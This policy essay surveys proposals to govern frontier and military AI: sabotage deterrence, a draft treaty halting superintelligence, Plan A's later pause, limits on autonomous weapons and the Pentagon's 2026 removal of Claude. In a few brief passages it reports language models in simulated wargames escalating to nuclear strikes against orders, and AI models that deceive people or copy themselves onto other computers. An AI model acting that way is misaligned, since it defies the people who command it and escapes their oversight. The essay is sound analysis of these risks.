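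The points from the race game show why the threat of sabotage could work even if sabotage would probably fail. A state got 4 points for racing alone and 3 if both sides held back. If successful sabotage would leave a lone racer with nothing, racing alone is worse on average than both sides holding back once sabotage has more than a one-in-four chance of success.

The threat has to be believable, which is harder. Suppose the state making the threat could regain at most 3 points by carrying it out, but would run a 10 per cent risk of a war in which it would lose 50. The expected loss of 5 points is more than it could gain, so its rival might not believe the threat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would answer that a rival's superintelligence threatens the state's survival, so doing nothing could be worse. Leaders would have to believe that before they risked attacking a nuclear power.

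### The critics, and the reply

*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned the comparison between mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence. Timing is an important difference. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which everybody can recognise. MAIM requires a state to strike first, at a project that has not yet hurt anyone, based on a guess about what the project will produce.

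In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold discusses how hard it is for states to monitor each other's AI projects. Satellites can find large data centres but can't detect a better training method. A state might miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one, and more aggressive spying could itself raise tensions.

The line has become harder to see since then because AI already does part of the work of building its successors. If AI's share of the research rises gradually, there will be no clear signal when it reaches 100%. A state that waits for proof may act too late, but if early signs were enough to justify an attack, it would already have grounds to attack several companies.

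Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) by comparing MAIM with the alternatives. Their defence has force because states could sabotage each other's AI projects whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy. Warning a rival about what would provoke an attack is safer than letting it find out by provoking one. This supports talking about red lines, but it doesn't show that the threat will deter anyone.

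### When the target also runs a hospital

MAIM is easiest to imagine against an isolated site used only to train one frontier model. An attacker who cut off its power would stop the training and little else.

If the same data centre also serves hospitals, banks and military intelligence, cutting the power would disrupt all of them. The victim might take the attack for the start of a war, especially if its armed forces suddenly lost services they relied on. These dangers make the threat to attack less believable, so entanglement weakens deterrence. It also gives a government a perverse reason to put a dangerous project in the same building as services that a rival would hesitate to hit.

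Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipate part of this. They recommend building data centres away from cities and distinguishing dangerous projects from acceptable uses, possibly using AI to carry out inspections. Distance would reduce deaths from a bombing, but it wouldn't help users hundreds of miles away whose software runs on the damaged machines. Dangerous projects may also be hard to distinguish, because owners can switch many accelerators between training and inference.

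More selective sabotage could avoid much of the harm. An intruder who corrupted the training data or code could spoil one model and leave other services running, even on shared hardware. But the developer might find the fault and restart from a saved copy, so the attacker would have to keep breaking in. Deterrence also requires the rival to know about the threat, and a state that reveals how it would break in helps the rival block the attack.

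MAIM and Amodei's plan conflict here. Anthropic is delaying its next model partly to improve security, which makes it harder for China to steal American models, but also to see what American companies are building or interfere with it. Amodei wants the American lead to be as large as possible to allow time to slow down. To Beijing, a large and growing lead with tighter security could look like the bid for dominance that rivals are supposed to punish under MAIM. Bauschard asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants, and a promise to use it slowly is unlikely to reassure Beijing if only Americans can check it. Evaluators who reported to both governments might reassure Beijing, but letting them in would require an agreement.

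## The case for a verified halt by treaty

Making evaluators answer to both the US and Chinese governments would require a treaty, and some people who want to slow AI think a treaty should come first. They want it to halt frontier development, under inspection, until researchers know how to control superintelligence.

### Why a race could defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman argue that a state that raced to superintelligence would risk an attack by a rival, loss of control over the system, and a seizure of power at home. They add that a decisive advantage would have to arrive very fast, because rivals could keep pace with gradual progress. They also argue that a state is most likely to lose control when capabilities grow that fast.

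The leader could avoid an attack in three ways. The rival might not understand what is at stake, but the case for racing depends on the rival understanding this. The leader might keep the project secret, but that is unlikely at the scale required. Or the rival might expect to win the race, in which case the leader could lose.

A leading state that avoided war would still face the other two dangers. If it had, say, an 80 per cent chance of escaping each of the three, its chance of escaping them all would be only about 50 per cent.

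Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. It has the same structure as the stag hunt, so both states would gain from a way to check on each other.

They think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the economy, which would put it well outside Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone. That description fits a secret government programme better than it fits today's frontier companies. For those companies, a limit on the size of a computation would be easier to check.

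### Who joins and who decides

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft of such a treaty, with fifteen articles and a commentary. Members would promise not to build superintelligence or do anything that materially advances towards it. The drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and think AI developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe.

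The United States and China would lead the treaty, but the aim is for every country to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States halted, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries halted, it would probably take a couple of years for somebody else to catch up.

At first, the two countries would be the only members of an Executive Council. Both would have to agree before the Council acted, and each could veto decisions by the technical body that runs inspections. Other powerful states might join the Council later, but the draft doesn't say whether Russia would. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI accelerators, could declare itself bound without signing.

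### Limits on chips and training

The draft covers any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. These clusters would have to be kept at declared sites, which inspectors would monitor. Large data centres could stay where they are, while the owners of small clusters might have to move them into bigger sites and use them remotely. Inspectors would also track new accelerators from the factory onwards, and the Council could cap production to prevent stockpiling.

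The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

- Below 10²² operations, developers need no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they must show inspectors their code and data, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.
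- Further training of a model that predates the treaty is illegal above 10²³.

Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban starts below the amount of compute used to train leading models in 2025. Scher and colleagues set the threshold low because nobody knows how much training is dangerous and because better methods get more out of the same compute. They describe all their numbers as guesses that need more study.

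An H100 can do just under 10¹⁵ useful operations a second in training, so a hundred of them would take about 117 days to reach 10²⁴. The table gives the times for other clusters and the date by which the drafters expect authorities to have registered them.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
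| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Except for the very largest clusters, authorities would register each size at about the time it could first finish an illegal training run. The largest could finish one within hours, but they are also the hardest to hide. (The articles themselves are more ambitious and give members 120 days to register everything.)

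The main risk in the draft treaty is that it leaves the AI chips in existence. A government that expelled the inspectors could start illegal training the same day. Scher and colleagues note that if members dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a breakout might take a decade or more. They chose to keep the hardware so that people could go on using existing AI.

### What armed forces and infrastructure could keep

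Hospitals, banks and railways could keep running the models they have, and companies could go on selling access to existing chatbots. Treaty members could trade ordinary chips with each other freely. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or robots for specific tasks, could continue.

The draft does not ban any weapon. Armed forces could keep using AI to steer drones, search images and plan maintenance, and the chips inside a missile would fall far below the 16-accelerator limit. Armed forces could also adapt existing models, and they would need no permission for training that used 10²² operations. By a common rule of thumb, that is enough to train a model of 70 billion parameters on about 24 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

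To train a model with more than 10²² operations, the Pentagon would have to show its training data to an international body and get a Chinese inspector's written approval. It is hard to imagine the Pentagon doing this with classified data, so the real limit on military training would probably be 10²² operations, a hundredth of the limit for everyone else.

The treaty does not exempt military or classified computing. It covers an intelligence agency's cluster like any other if the cluster exceeds the size limit, though sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. If the technical body can't be confident that a site complies, the accelerators there must be switched off.

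A blanket military exemption would defeat the treaty, because a government could move its frontier training to an army base and then use the resulting model for anything. The draft contains no such exemption, but its voting rules partly create one for the United States and China. Either country could veto an order to switch off its own military cluster. Either could also block a surprise inspection of a suspected site on its territory, because these inspections need the Council's unanimous approval.

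Scher and colleagues would still have each country rely on its own spies as well as the inspectors, and a refusal would itself be a warning. Barring a country from voting on its own case would close the gap but make the treaty harder for Washington and Beijing to sign.

The promise that existing systems can keep running may already be out of date. The draft calls for closer monitoring of training than of inference because, in August 2025, models did not seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warn that once models can automate much of AI research, governments will also have to control what finished models do. By September 2026, Amodei said that AI was already helping to build its successors. A treaty signed now would probably need inspectors to check what existing models are working on, including those on military servers.

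### Banning research

As Finke points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a cap on compute would not pause AI development, because better data and methods would keep improving models. The draft therefore restricts research into more capable general-purpose AI, better AI chips, and training spread across unmonitored sites. An international division would decide whether to prohibit this work or allow it under monitoring, case by case. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

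The restriction on chip research is the most likely to affect ordinary electronics. Manufacturers use some of the same processes to make AI accelerators and phone chips, so slower progress in making accelerators could also slow progress in phones.

The draft's plan for enforcing the ban relies on the small number of people who can do frontier research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials would interview researchers, track their jobs and offer asylum to whistleblowers. An unfamiliar method in an approved training run would suggest that somebody had broken the rules.

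The drafters admit that small projects could still escape notice. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of a rival proposal, a research ban meant to slow progress at least tenfold would probably require intrusive surveillance and cause many disputes about what counts as legitimate research. A looser ban could still help, because most researchers want legal jobs, and secret work is harder to fund and staff.

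Tracking people is also less useful when AI agents do part of the research. But agents run on accelerators, so inspectors could look for them there. This is another reason a treaty signed now would have to monitor inference.

### Outsiders, force and withdrawal

Members would normally refuse to sell AI accelerators, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the treaty. They would also need permission to sell those countries any other chip made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology, including phone processors. So if Russia stayed out, the treaty would restrict its supply of ordinary electronics, while members' supply would be mostly unrestricted.

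If trade restrictions and sanctions failed, any member could take what the draft calls "protective actions" against a country that appeared to be building superintelligence. These include sabotaging its computers, seizing its chips and bombing its data centres. Force would be a last resort and would have to be proportionate, and the attacker would have to say publicly what would make it stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

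The treaty's threat of attack is close to the mutual sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed, but it has written rules. Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent and allows the treaty to limit its use. But a nuclear-armed country outside the treaty would not have promised to accept an attack.

The trigger is also very sensitive, because the draft presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A hundred H100s, worth about $3 million at 2025 prices, could exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in four months. The rule on proportionality should prevent a war over that, but members would often disagree about which violations justified force. Katzke and Futerman would reply that an unrestricted race also gives states a reason to attack, with no agreed way to settle the dispute first.

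A member could leave the treaty with a year's notice if its supreme interests were at stake. It would have to give up or disable its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and others could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. The more its hospitals and armed forces relied on those clusters, the more it would lose by leaving. That would discourage members from leaving, but it would also make governments more reluctant to join.

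### Getting there in stages

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. They propose gradual steps, starting with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders that includes a promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. The two governments would then set up secure lines between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems, and announce large training runs in advance.

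In the third stage, the two sides would negotiate the limits and jointly test inspections, and in the fourth the full agreement would take effect. The early steps could reduce the risk of misunderstandings even if the halt never came, and none of them requires either side to give up a military system.

### Plan A, a later pause

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the *AI 2027* scenario, would let AI become much more capable before pausing it. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four others, recommends delaying superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. In the scenario, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, according to the project's announcement.

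Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to the plan, explains how it would work. The United States and China would take joint control of the AI chip supply, locate about 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and put them in data centres that both countries could inspect. They would then raise a shared ceiling on AI capability until the mid-2030s, when models would be about as able as the best human experts. They would pause at that level and use those models to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

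| | Draft agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| When the pause starts | When the agreement takes effect | Around 2035 |
| Most capable AI allowed | About the level of existing models | Top human experts |
| Chip production | Replacements and modest growth | Up to fourfold growth a year |
| AI research | Restricted, with some kinds banned | Companies share their methods publicly |

Plan A argues against a longer pause because the agreement would not last. Arms treaties tend to collapse within a few decades, training keeps getting cheaper, and a country that hid 1.5 per cent of its chips might gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade. Plan A concludes that the two governments should use the time they have, and that near-human AI would help them use it well.

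Scher and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to count on AI systems to help solve safety problems. The early systems might not be trustworthy, and systems able to solve the hardest problems might already be too dangerous to build. Plan A would address this by keeping the AI in guarded data centres, where people and other AI systems would watch it. If these safeguards would work, a permanent halt at today's level gives up a great deal for little reason, but if they would not, Plan A stops too late.

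Plan A also risks making a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Chip production that quadruples each year grows roughly a thousandfold in five years, so a new race could start with far more hardware. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that a badly managed pause could leave the world worse off for this reason. The proposed remedy is to let each side destroy the other's new computing capacity if the deal breaks down. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes switches held by the rival and American data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them without bloodshed.

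A military that relied on those data centres would give its main rival a way to turn off part of its defences. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that whichever country relied less on AI could use the switch to gain an advantage. It also objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes, and that in one scene the two presidents shout and bargain instead. One of Plan A's authors replied that even this would be better than the current situation, and invited critics to suggest a better system.

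The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction, though it thinks the plan is plausible enough to aim for.

### Who would control the compute

Both proposals give governments more power over computing. Under the draft agreement, amendments take effect once the Executive Council agrees, so at first the United States and China could rewrite the rules for every other member. Scher and colleagues reply that without a halt, between one and ten people might control superintelligence. That risk is a good reason to prefer the treaty to a race, but it doesn't justify letting two governments amend the treaty alone.

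Plan A would involve closer surveillance because it allows more capable AI. *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that governments would have physical access to most of what people and businesses ask AI to do. Some services would have to delete users' data, but the critique notes that nothing would stop a government from dropping that rule and keeping the rest of the plan.

The author who replied said Plan A would still work with much more private use. He also argued that the plan would spread power by keeping more companies in more countries at the frontier and by letting the public see how they train their models. These measures would make secret abuse harder, but they wouldn't stop two governments that agreed to spy on their own citizens.

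### How a halt would end

Scher and colleagues would keep their treaty in force for as long as necessary, possibly decades. They suggest lifting the restrictions after safety researchers have had years of success and agree that their methods work, but they do not specify the exact conditions.

Finke examines how governments might set the conditions for ending a halt. They could appoint a council of experts, but the experts might weigh the risks differently, and governments would not want to be bound by their verdict. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but companies could spend the final months preparing to race. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties Finke reviews specifies an achievement that would end it.

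Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out when AI development can safely resume, so governments would not have to settle that question before signing. They could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, instead of the year in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Four months is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members could respond if an outsider started one. But the remaining members would also have only four months to respond if the United States or China withdrew.

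## The case for limiting military uses and leaving development alone

Some people would let frontier AI development continue but restrict how armed forces use it. Cheating on those restrictions would matter less than cheating on a halt to frontier training. Secretly breaking a halt might give a country a decisive lead within months, while secretly letting its drones choose their own targets would give it an edge on part of a battlefield.

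In *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (2024), Anna Péczeli of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States proposes letting states compete in AI but restricting its most destabilising uses. One reason is that arms-control treaties have traditionally relied on counting things such as warheads and missiles, and nobody can count AI that way. Satellites also can't show what software does, and states are unlikely to ban something with so many civilian uses. Many of the restrictions Péczeli proposes would be political promises, which are quicker to agree and easier to update than treaties, but also easier to break.

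Péczeli also suggests export controls on training data, trained models and specialised hardware for military use, partly to delay rivals, so she doesn't leave development entirely alone. But she rejects an agreement to limit development on all sides.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, thinks a complete ban on them is "just not realistic". He told 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that no major military power supports one. Many campaigners for a ban had helped win treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, but governments have seen those weapons differently since Russia invaded Ukraine. Scharre would instead look for narrower rules that armed forces might accept.

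### Nuclear launch

One such rule would forbid any machine from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Scharre illustrates the danger with the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a computer reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov knew that the warning system was new and thought a real attack would involve far more, so he reported the alert as a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles.

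A human who makes the final decision could still base it on bad advice from a machine. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre described VRYAN, a Soviet system of the 1980s meant to predict a surprise attack. The KGB rewarded its agents for sending reports, so they filled the system with bogus data. Scharre wants the US military to specify which uses of AI its policy of human control allows. He also suggests checking one AI system's warnings against those of another trained on different data, much as the military already seeks confirmation from both satellites and radar.

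Other countries could read a government's published policy, but they couldn't see how its command system worked. Péczeli accepts that this kind of rule may be impossible to verify. She also proposes that states promise not to launch cyber operations against each other's nuclear command systems, backed by the threat of a response in kind. A state that found an intruder would have some evidence of a violation, but enforcing the promise would then mean another attack on nuclear command, which is dangerous.

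Her proposal to protect early-warning satellites would be much easier to check. The United States, Russia and China would each keep their satellites a minimum distance, perhaps 700 kilometres, from the others' high-altitude satellites. Rivals can track a satellite's position without knowing anything about its software.

### Human control over lethal force

Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist and peace researcher, wants a treaty that requires an accountable person to control every attack by an uncrewed weapon. The treaty he proposes in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) would still allow remotely controlled drones and automatic close-range defences such as the Phalanx gun on American warships.

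The rule would slow armies down, and Altmann thinks speed is their main reason for wanting autonomous weapons. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, has asked how the United States would respond if its competitors used "Terminators" that made worse decisions but made them faster. Jamming is another problem, because an operator who has lost contact with a drone can't approve an attack.

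Scharre suggests banning only autonomous weapons that target people. Armies could still use autonomous weapons against tanks, ships and radars, where he thinks the military need is greater. A soldier can climb out of a tank and run away, he argues, but "can't stop being a person". He concedes that jamming in Ukraine gives armies a reason to want autonomous weapons against people too. Investigators could often establish what a drone hit, but not always what it was aiming at. If it killed soldiers standing beside a truck, its owner could say that the truck was the target.

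States could also restrict where autonomous weapons operate, for example by keeping them out of cities. Altmann's exception for ship defences is similar, since those guns fire only at threats near the ship. The location of an attack is usually easier to establish than whether a person or a machine chose the target. But a rule about location would not protect soldiers trying to surrender inside the permitted area.

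### Preventing an accidental war

Scharre worries about a "flash war", in which the two sides' autonomous systems react to each other too fast for people to intervene. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices move too violently, but nobody can suspend a war in the same way. He would instead have each side build limits into its own systems. For example, a swarm of drones might be allowed to attack ten targets before a person had to authorise more.

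A rival couldn't see such a limit, and if it learned the number, it could send that many decoys to use it up. An army has its own reason to install circuit breakers, because it doesn't want its weapons to start a war by mistake, but it will be tempted to switch the breakers off once a war has begun.

Scharre also proposes an agreement on autonomous ships and aircraft, modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement. It would set rules for how these craft behave near a rival's forces and how their owners communicate what the craft will do. Rivals could observe much of this directly. If the rules set a minimum distance between ships, for example, a ship that came too close would break them whether a person or a computer was steering. Scharre intends the agreement for peacetime confrontations and doesn't expect it to hold in a war.

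If an autonomous system malfunctioned, its owner could notify the other side. Péczeli recommends that every nuclear power set up a risk reduction centre, which could handle such messages, though the other side would still have to believe them. Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, warn in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that a government may be unable to explain why its AI failed or guarantee that it won't fail again. They want communication procedures in place before armies deploy the weapons.

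### Hardening infrastructure

A country can protect its own power grid, telephone networks and command systems without a rival's agreement, so verification isn't a problem. Péczeli recommends backup systems for nuclear command and small devices for nuclear communications on satellites built for other purposes. These devices would make the network harder to destroy, but they would also increase entanglement, since an attack on an ordinary satellite could then look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

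Others argue for hardening society as a whole. The American research organisation RAND (2026) proposes making resilience, "the ability to withstand shocks, adapt, and recover", the central goal of AI policy. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protections that don't depend on keeping dangerous models from people who would misuse them. Such protections have an advantage over a treaty, because a well-protected power grid is safer from terrorists and from countries that never signed.

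*Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), compares the use of AI in infrastructure to utilities connecting their systems to the internet, which began in the 1990s. The utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. AI also needs electricity, water and telecommunications, so a power cut could disable the software that engineers rely on to restore power.

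Pendleton and colleagues want operators to add protections now, before changing course becomes too difficult and expensive. Their argument is close to Collingridge's, and it is also a reason to slow deployment in critical infrastructure until the protections are ready. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake.

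### What an inspector could learn about a drone

Suppose an army owns 10,000 identical armed drones. The software finds a vehicle, sends a picture to an operator and waits for approval before attacking. A second version is the same except that it doesn't wait. The army could install the second version the day after an inspection.

| Evidence | On Monday | After Tuesday's update |
|---|---|---|
| The drone's exterior | It can carry weapons | No change |
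| Its electronics | It can receive commands and run AI | No change |
| Its software, if the army shows it | This copy waits for approval | Monday's finding is out of date |
| Its behaviour in combat | None yet | Very fast reactions may suggest autonomy |
| Secure records of attacks | None yet | They can show whether an operator gave the command |

FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, similarly pointed out that manufacturers could legally export an earlier generation of drones, and that buyers could later make them autonomous by changing the software.

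A drone's hardware sometimes indicates whether it operated autonomously. Zachary Kallenborn of King's College London explains in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025) that a drone that cannot receive remote commands probably did. If a drone had no specialised AI chip, that would be strong evidence that it could not operate autonomously. The drones in this example have both a receiver and a chip, so their hardware is compatible with either version.

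The army would probably refuse to show inspectors its software, as Vaynman and Volpe expect. If it agreed, the inspectors could take a digital fingerprint of the approved version and check later for changes. But armies at war update their drones every few weeks for ordinary reasons, so a change would be weak evidence of a violation. A working paper from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, ICRAC (2018), calls it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option.

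Altmann and his colleague Mark Gubrud therefore proposed checking attacks afterwards:

1. During each attack, the control station records what the operator sees and does, including video of the operator's hands on the controls. The drone separately records when it fires.
2. A program turns each record into a short code, called a hash. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the code, but changing even one bit of the record would produce a different code.
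3. The control station sends its code to the drone, as evidence that the two were in contact.
4. Inspectors collect the codes. Months later, when the records are no longer useful to an enemy, they ask to see the originals for some attacks and check that they match.

Inspectors wouldn't need to examine many attacks to catch widespread cheating. If 5 per cent of the recorded attacks had no human approval, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

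However, they can sample only the attacks that the army recorded. The army could keep autonomous attacks out of the records, or have an operator approve every target without looking. The codes would show that nobody had changed a recording since the attack, but not that the operator had made a real decision. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study possible ways of cheating.

Other evidence could reveal some of the missing attacks. Russia and Ukraine have each fielded more than a million drones and lost many, and Kallenborn suggests that investigators could recover flight logs and images from the wreckage. Encryption or a self-destruct device might prevent this. Hundreds of drones adapting together to events would also suggest autonomy, because people would struggle to control so many at once. However, drones following preprogrammed routes can look similar.

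Inspectors could not know in advance whether the army would obey the rule, but they would have a fair chance of discovering large-scale cheating within a year or so. That would be far too late to respond to a breakout in frontier AI. It may be soon enough for a rule about how armies fight, because sanctions and trials for other violations of the laws of war also come afterwards.

### Do promises work without verification?

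A ban on all armed drones would be easier to check, because inspectors can see bomb bays and weapon mounts. But about 40 countries already had armed drones in 2024, and Altmann didn't expect those countries to give them up soon. He thought autonomous weapons were still new enough to ban, though perhaps only for a few more years.

Fujimoto and Benz compare AI with two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. A treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable measurement shows how an AI model will behave in a crisis. In experiments they describe, language models acting as national decision-makers sometimes escalated to nuclear strikes, and in one study some did so against orders. The models are now old and the wars were simulated, but a government can't be sure of keeping a promise about how its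 AI will behave if it can't predict that behaviour.

Péczeli replies that promises can influence behaviour even when nobody can verify them. If powerful states follow a rule and others come to expect it, breaking it becomes less acceptable. She admits that this takes time and suggests starting with weapons and practices that states have already decided to avoid.

Some rules may also need little verification because a state would want to follow them anyway. A government that let an unreliable machine launch nuclear weapons would endanger itself whatever its rivals did, so holding back could be its dominant choice in the race game. But a government that fears losing its missiles in a surprise attack may want to automate retaliation.

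Human approval for drone attacks is different, because an army that abandons it may win more battles. Unverified promises are therefore most believable when keeping them puts armies at the least disadvantage. Fujimoto and Benz add that each side has reason to want humans in control of its rival's forces, even if it trusts those humans very little, because fully autonomous forces could be worse.

### Dangers that arise during development

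None of these limits would have prevented the cyberattacks that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, because the AI agents responsible were not military systems. A company could also lose control of a model while training it or using it to build a successor. And a country that developed superintelligence first might not keep its promises about drones.

Fujimoto and Benz would partly limit development by restricting compute for military AI only. This would spare civilian AI, but it falls in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone. An army could also adapt a civilian model trained without a limit.

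Scharre would encourage AI companies to show how they guard against models that deceive people or copy themselves to other computers, and to spread good practices. That could make development safer without slowing it, if the safeguards work and companies choose to use them.

Kapoor and colleagues question how quickly more capable models will transform society, because people and organisations change slowly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but report that expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced in their tests. They also acknowledge rapid progress on tasks with easily checked answers. Much of the work of improving a model, such as making its code run faster, is of that kind, so the rejected papers are weak evidence that AI can't speed up its own development.

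An earlier paper by Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology that people can control. That is a good reason to consider the downsides of a halt, but the argument depends on AI turning out to be that kind of technology.

Resilience also depends on defenders keeping up with attackers. In cybersecurity, Scharre sees good arguments on both sides of whether they will. AI can help defenders find and fix faults, and software written by AI may eventually have fewer of them. But many organisations are slow to install existing fixes, and attackers may be more willing than defenders to use an AI system they can't fully predict. If defenders fall behind, they will need more time, which limits on military uses won't provide.

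## How far American, Chinese and Russian forces depend on advanced AI

What an army would lose from an AI slowdown depends on what it uses AI for and whether those uses require better models than it already has. Direct evidence is scarce because armed forces rarely give up a technology that works. The closest thing to an experiment came in 2026, when the Pentagon got rid of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The order came one day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

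### The removal of Claude

Anthropic says that in June 2024 it became the first company to put frontier models on the US government's classified networks (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). In July 2025 it signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The two sides then fell out over the terms, because the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic thought current models were too unreliable for such weapons.

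On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk. No American company had been given that label before, though the US government had taken similar action against foreign firms such as Huawei.

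A Pentagon memo of 6 March gave commanders 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Anthropic's AI. The order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, but Claude was not necessarily running in all of them. Contractors also had to stop using Claude on Pentagon work. Commanders could ask for an exemption only for critical tasks with "no viable alternative".

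Claude was mainly used to go through large numbers of intelligence reports, find patterns and summarise them, a source told CBS News. Some of this work was done inside the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir built and the Pentagon uses to organise its intelligence. Analysts found satellite images and drone footage in Maven and passed the data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets, according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline. Officials also used the technology to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors.

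Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said the Pentagon used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent and had not connected it to any weapon, as Scientific American reported in *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* But the Pentagon still used it close to decisions about whom to attack. Early in the war, the retired admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News that American forces were processing about a thousand potential targets a day, and that AI was doing work that used to take days of analysis.

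### Why it took 220 days

Swapping one model for another takes minutes, according to Scientific American. Replacing everything people have built around the model takes longer. Developers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to make many of Maven's prompts and automated workflows, according to two people cited in a Reuters report carried by Military Times. One of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Pentagon staff also stood to lose the agents they had made to search large collections of data.

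Replacement software then needs security approval. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. ExecutiveGov reports in *Cameron Stanley* that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer also said approvals can take up to 18 months, and that the department was looking for ways to speed them up.

| Date in 2026 | Days after the order | Event |
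|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's products |
| 28 February | 1 | The United States and Israel attack Iran |
| 6 March | 7 | A Pentagon memo allows 180 days for the removal |
| 1 May | 63 | Eight other companies have agreements covering classified systems |
| 2 September | 187 | The 180 days run out |
| 10 September | 195 | A senior official says about 90 per cent of the work has moved |
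| 30 September | 215 | The Pentagon's later deadline passes |
| 5 October | 220 | The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

The removal took 220 days, well short of Saunders's lowest estimate. But that is a poor measure of how hard the job was, because some of the people doing it were in no hurry. Some staff delayed because they were still using Claude to create workflows, and an information chief at one federal agency planned to go slowly in the hope that Anthropic and the government would settle. From 26 March, a court order also blocked part of the government's action, but it still let the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems.

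It is also unclear when the work finished. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90 per cent had moved to other suppliers and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). By then the Pentagon had set itself a deadline of 30 September, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

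Several people told the BBC, however, that Claude was still in use in the week before 5 October, for research, intelligence and operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven. Both accounts could be true if Michael meant only that replacements were in place in Maven, not that everybody had switched to them. Michael had a reason to make the switch sound easy, and most of the BBC's sources, who included contractors, were anonymous.

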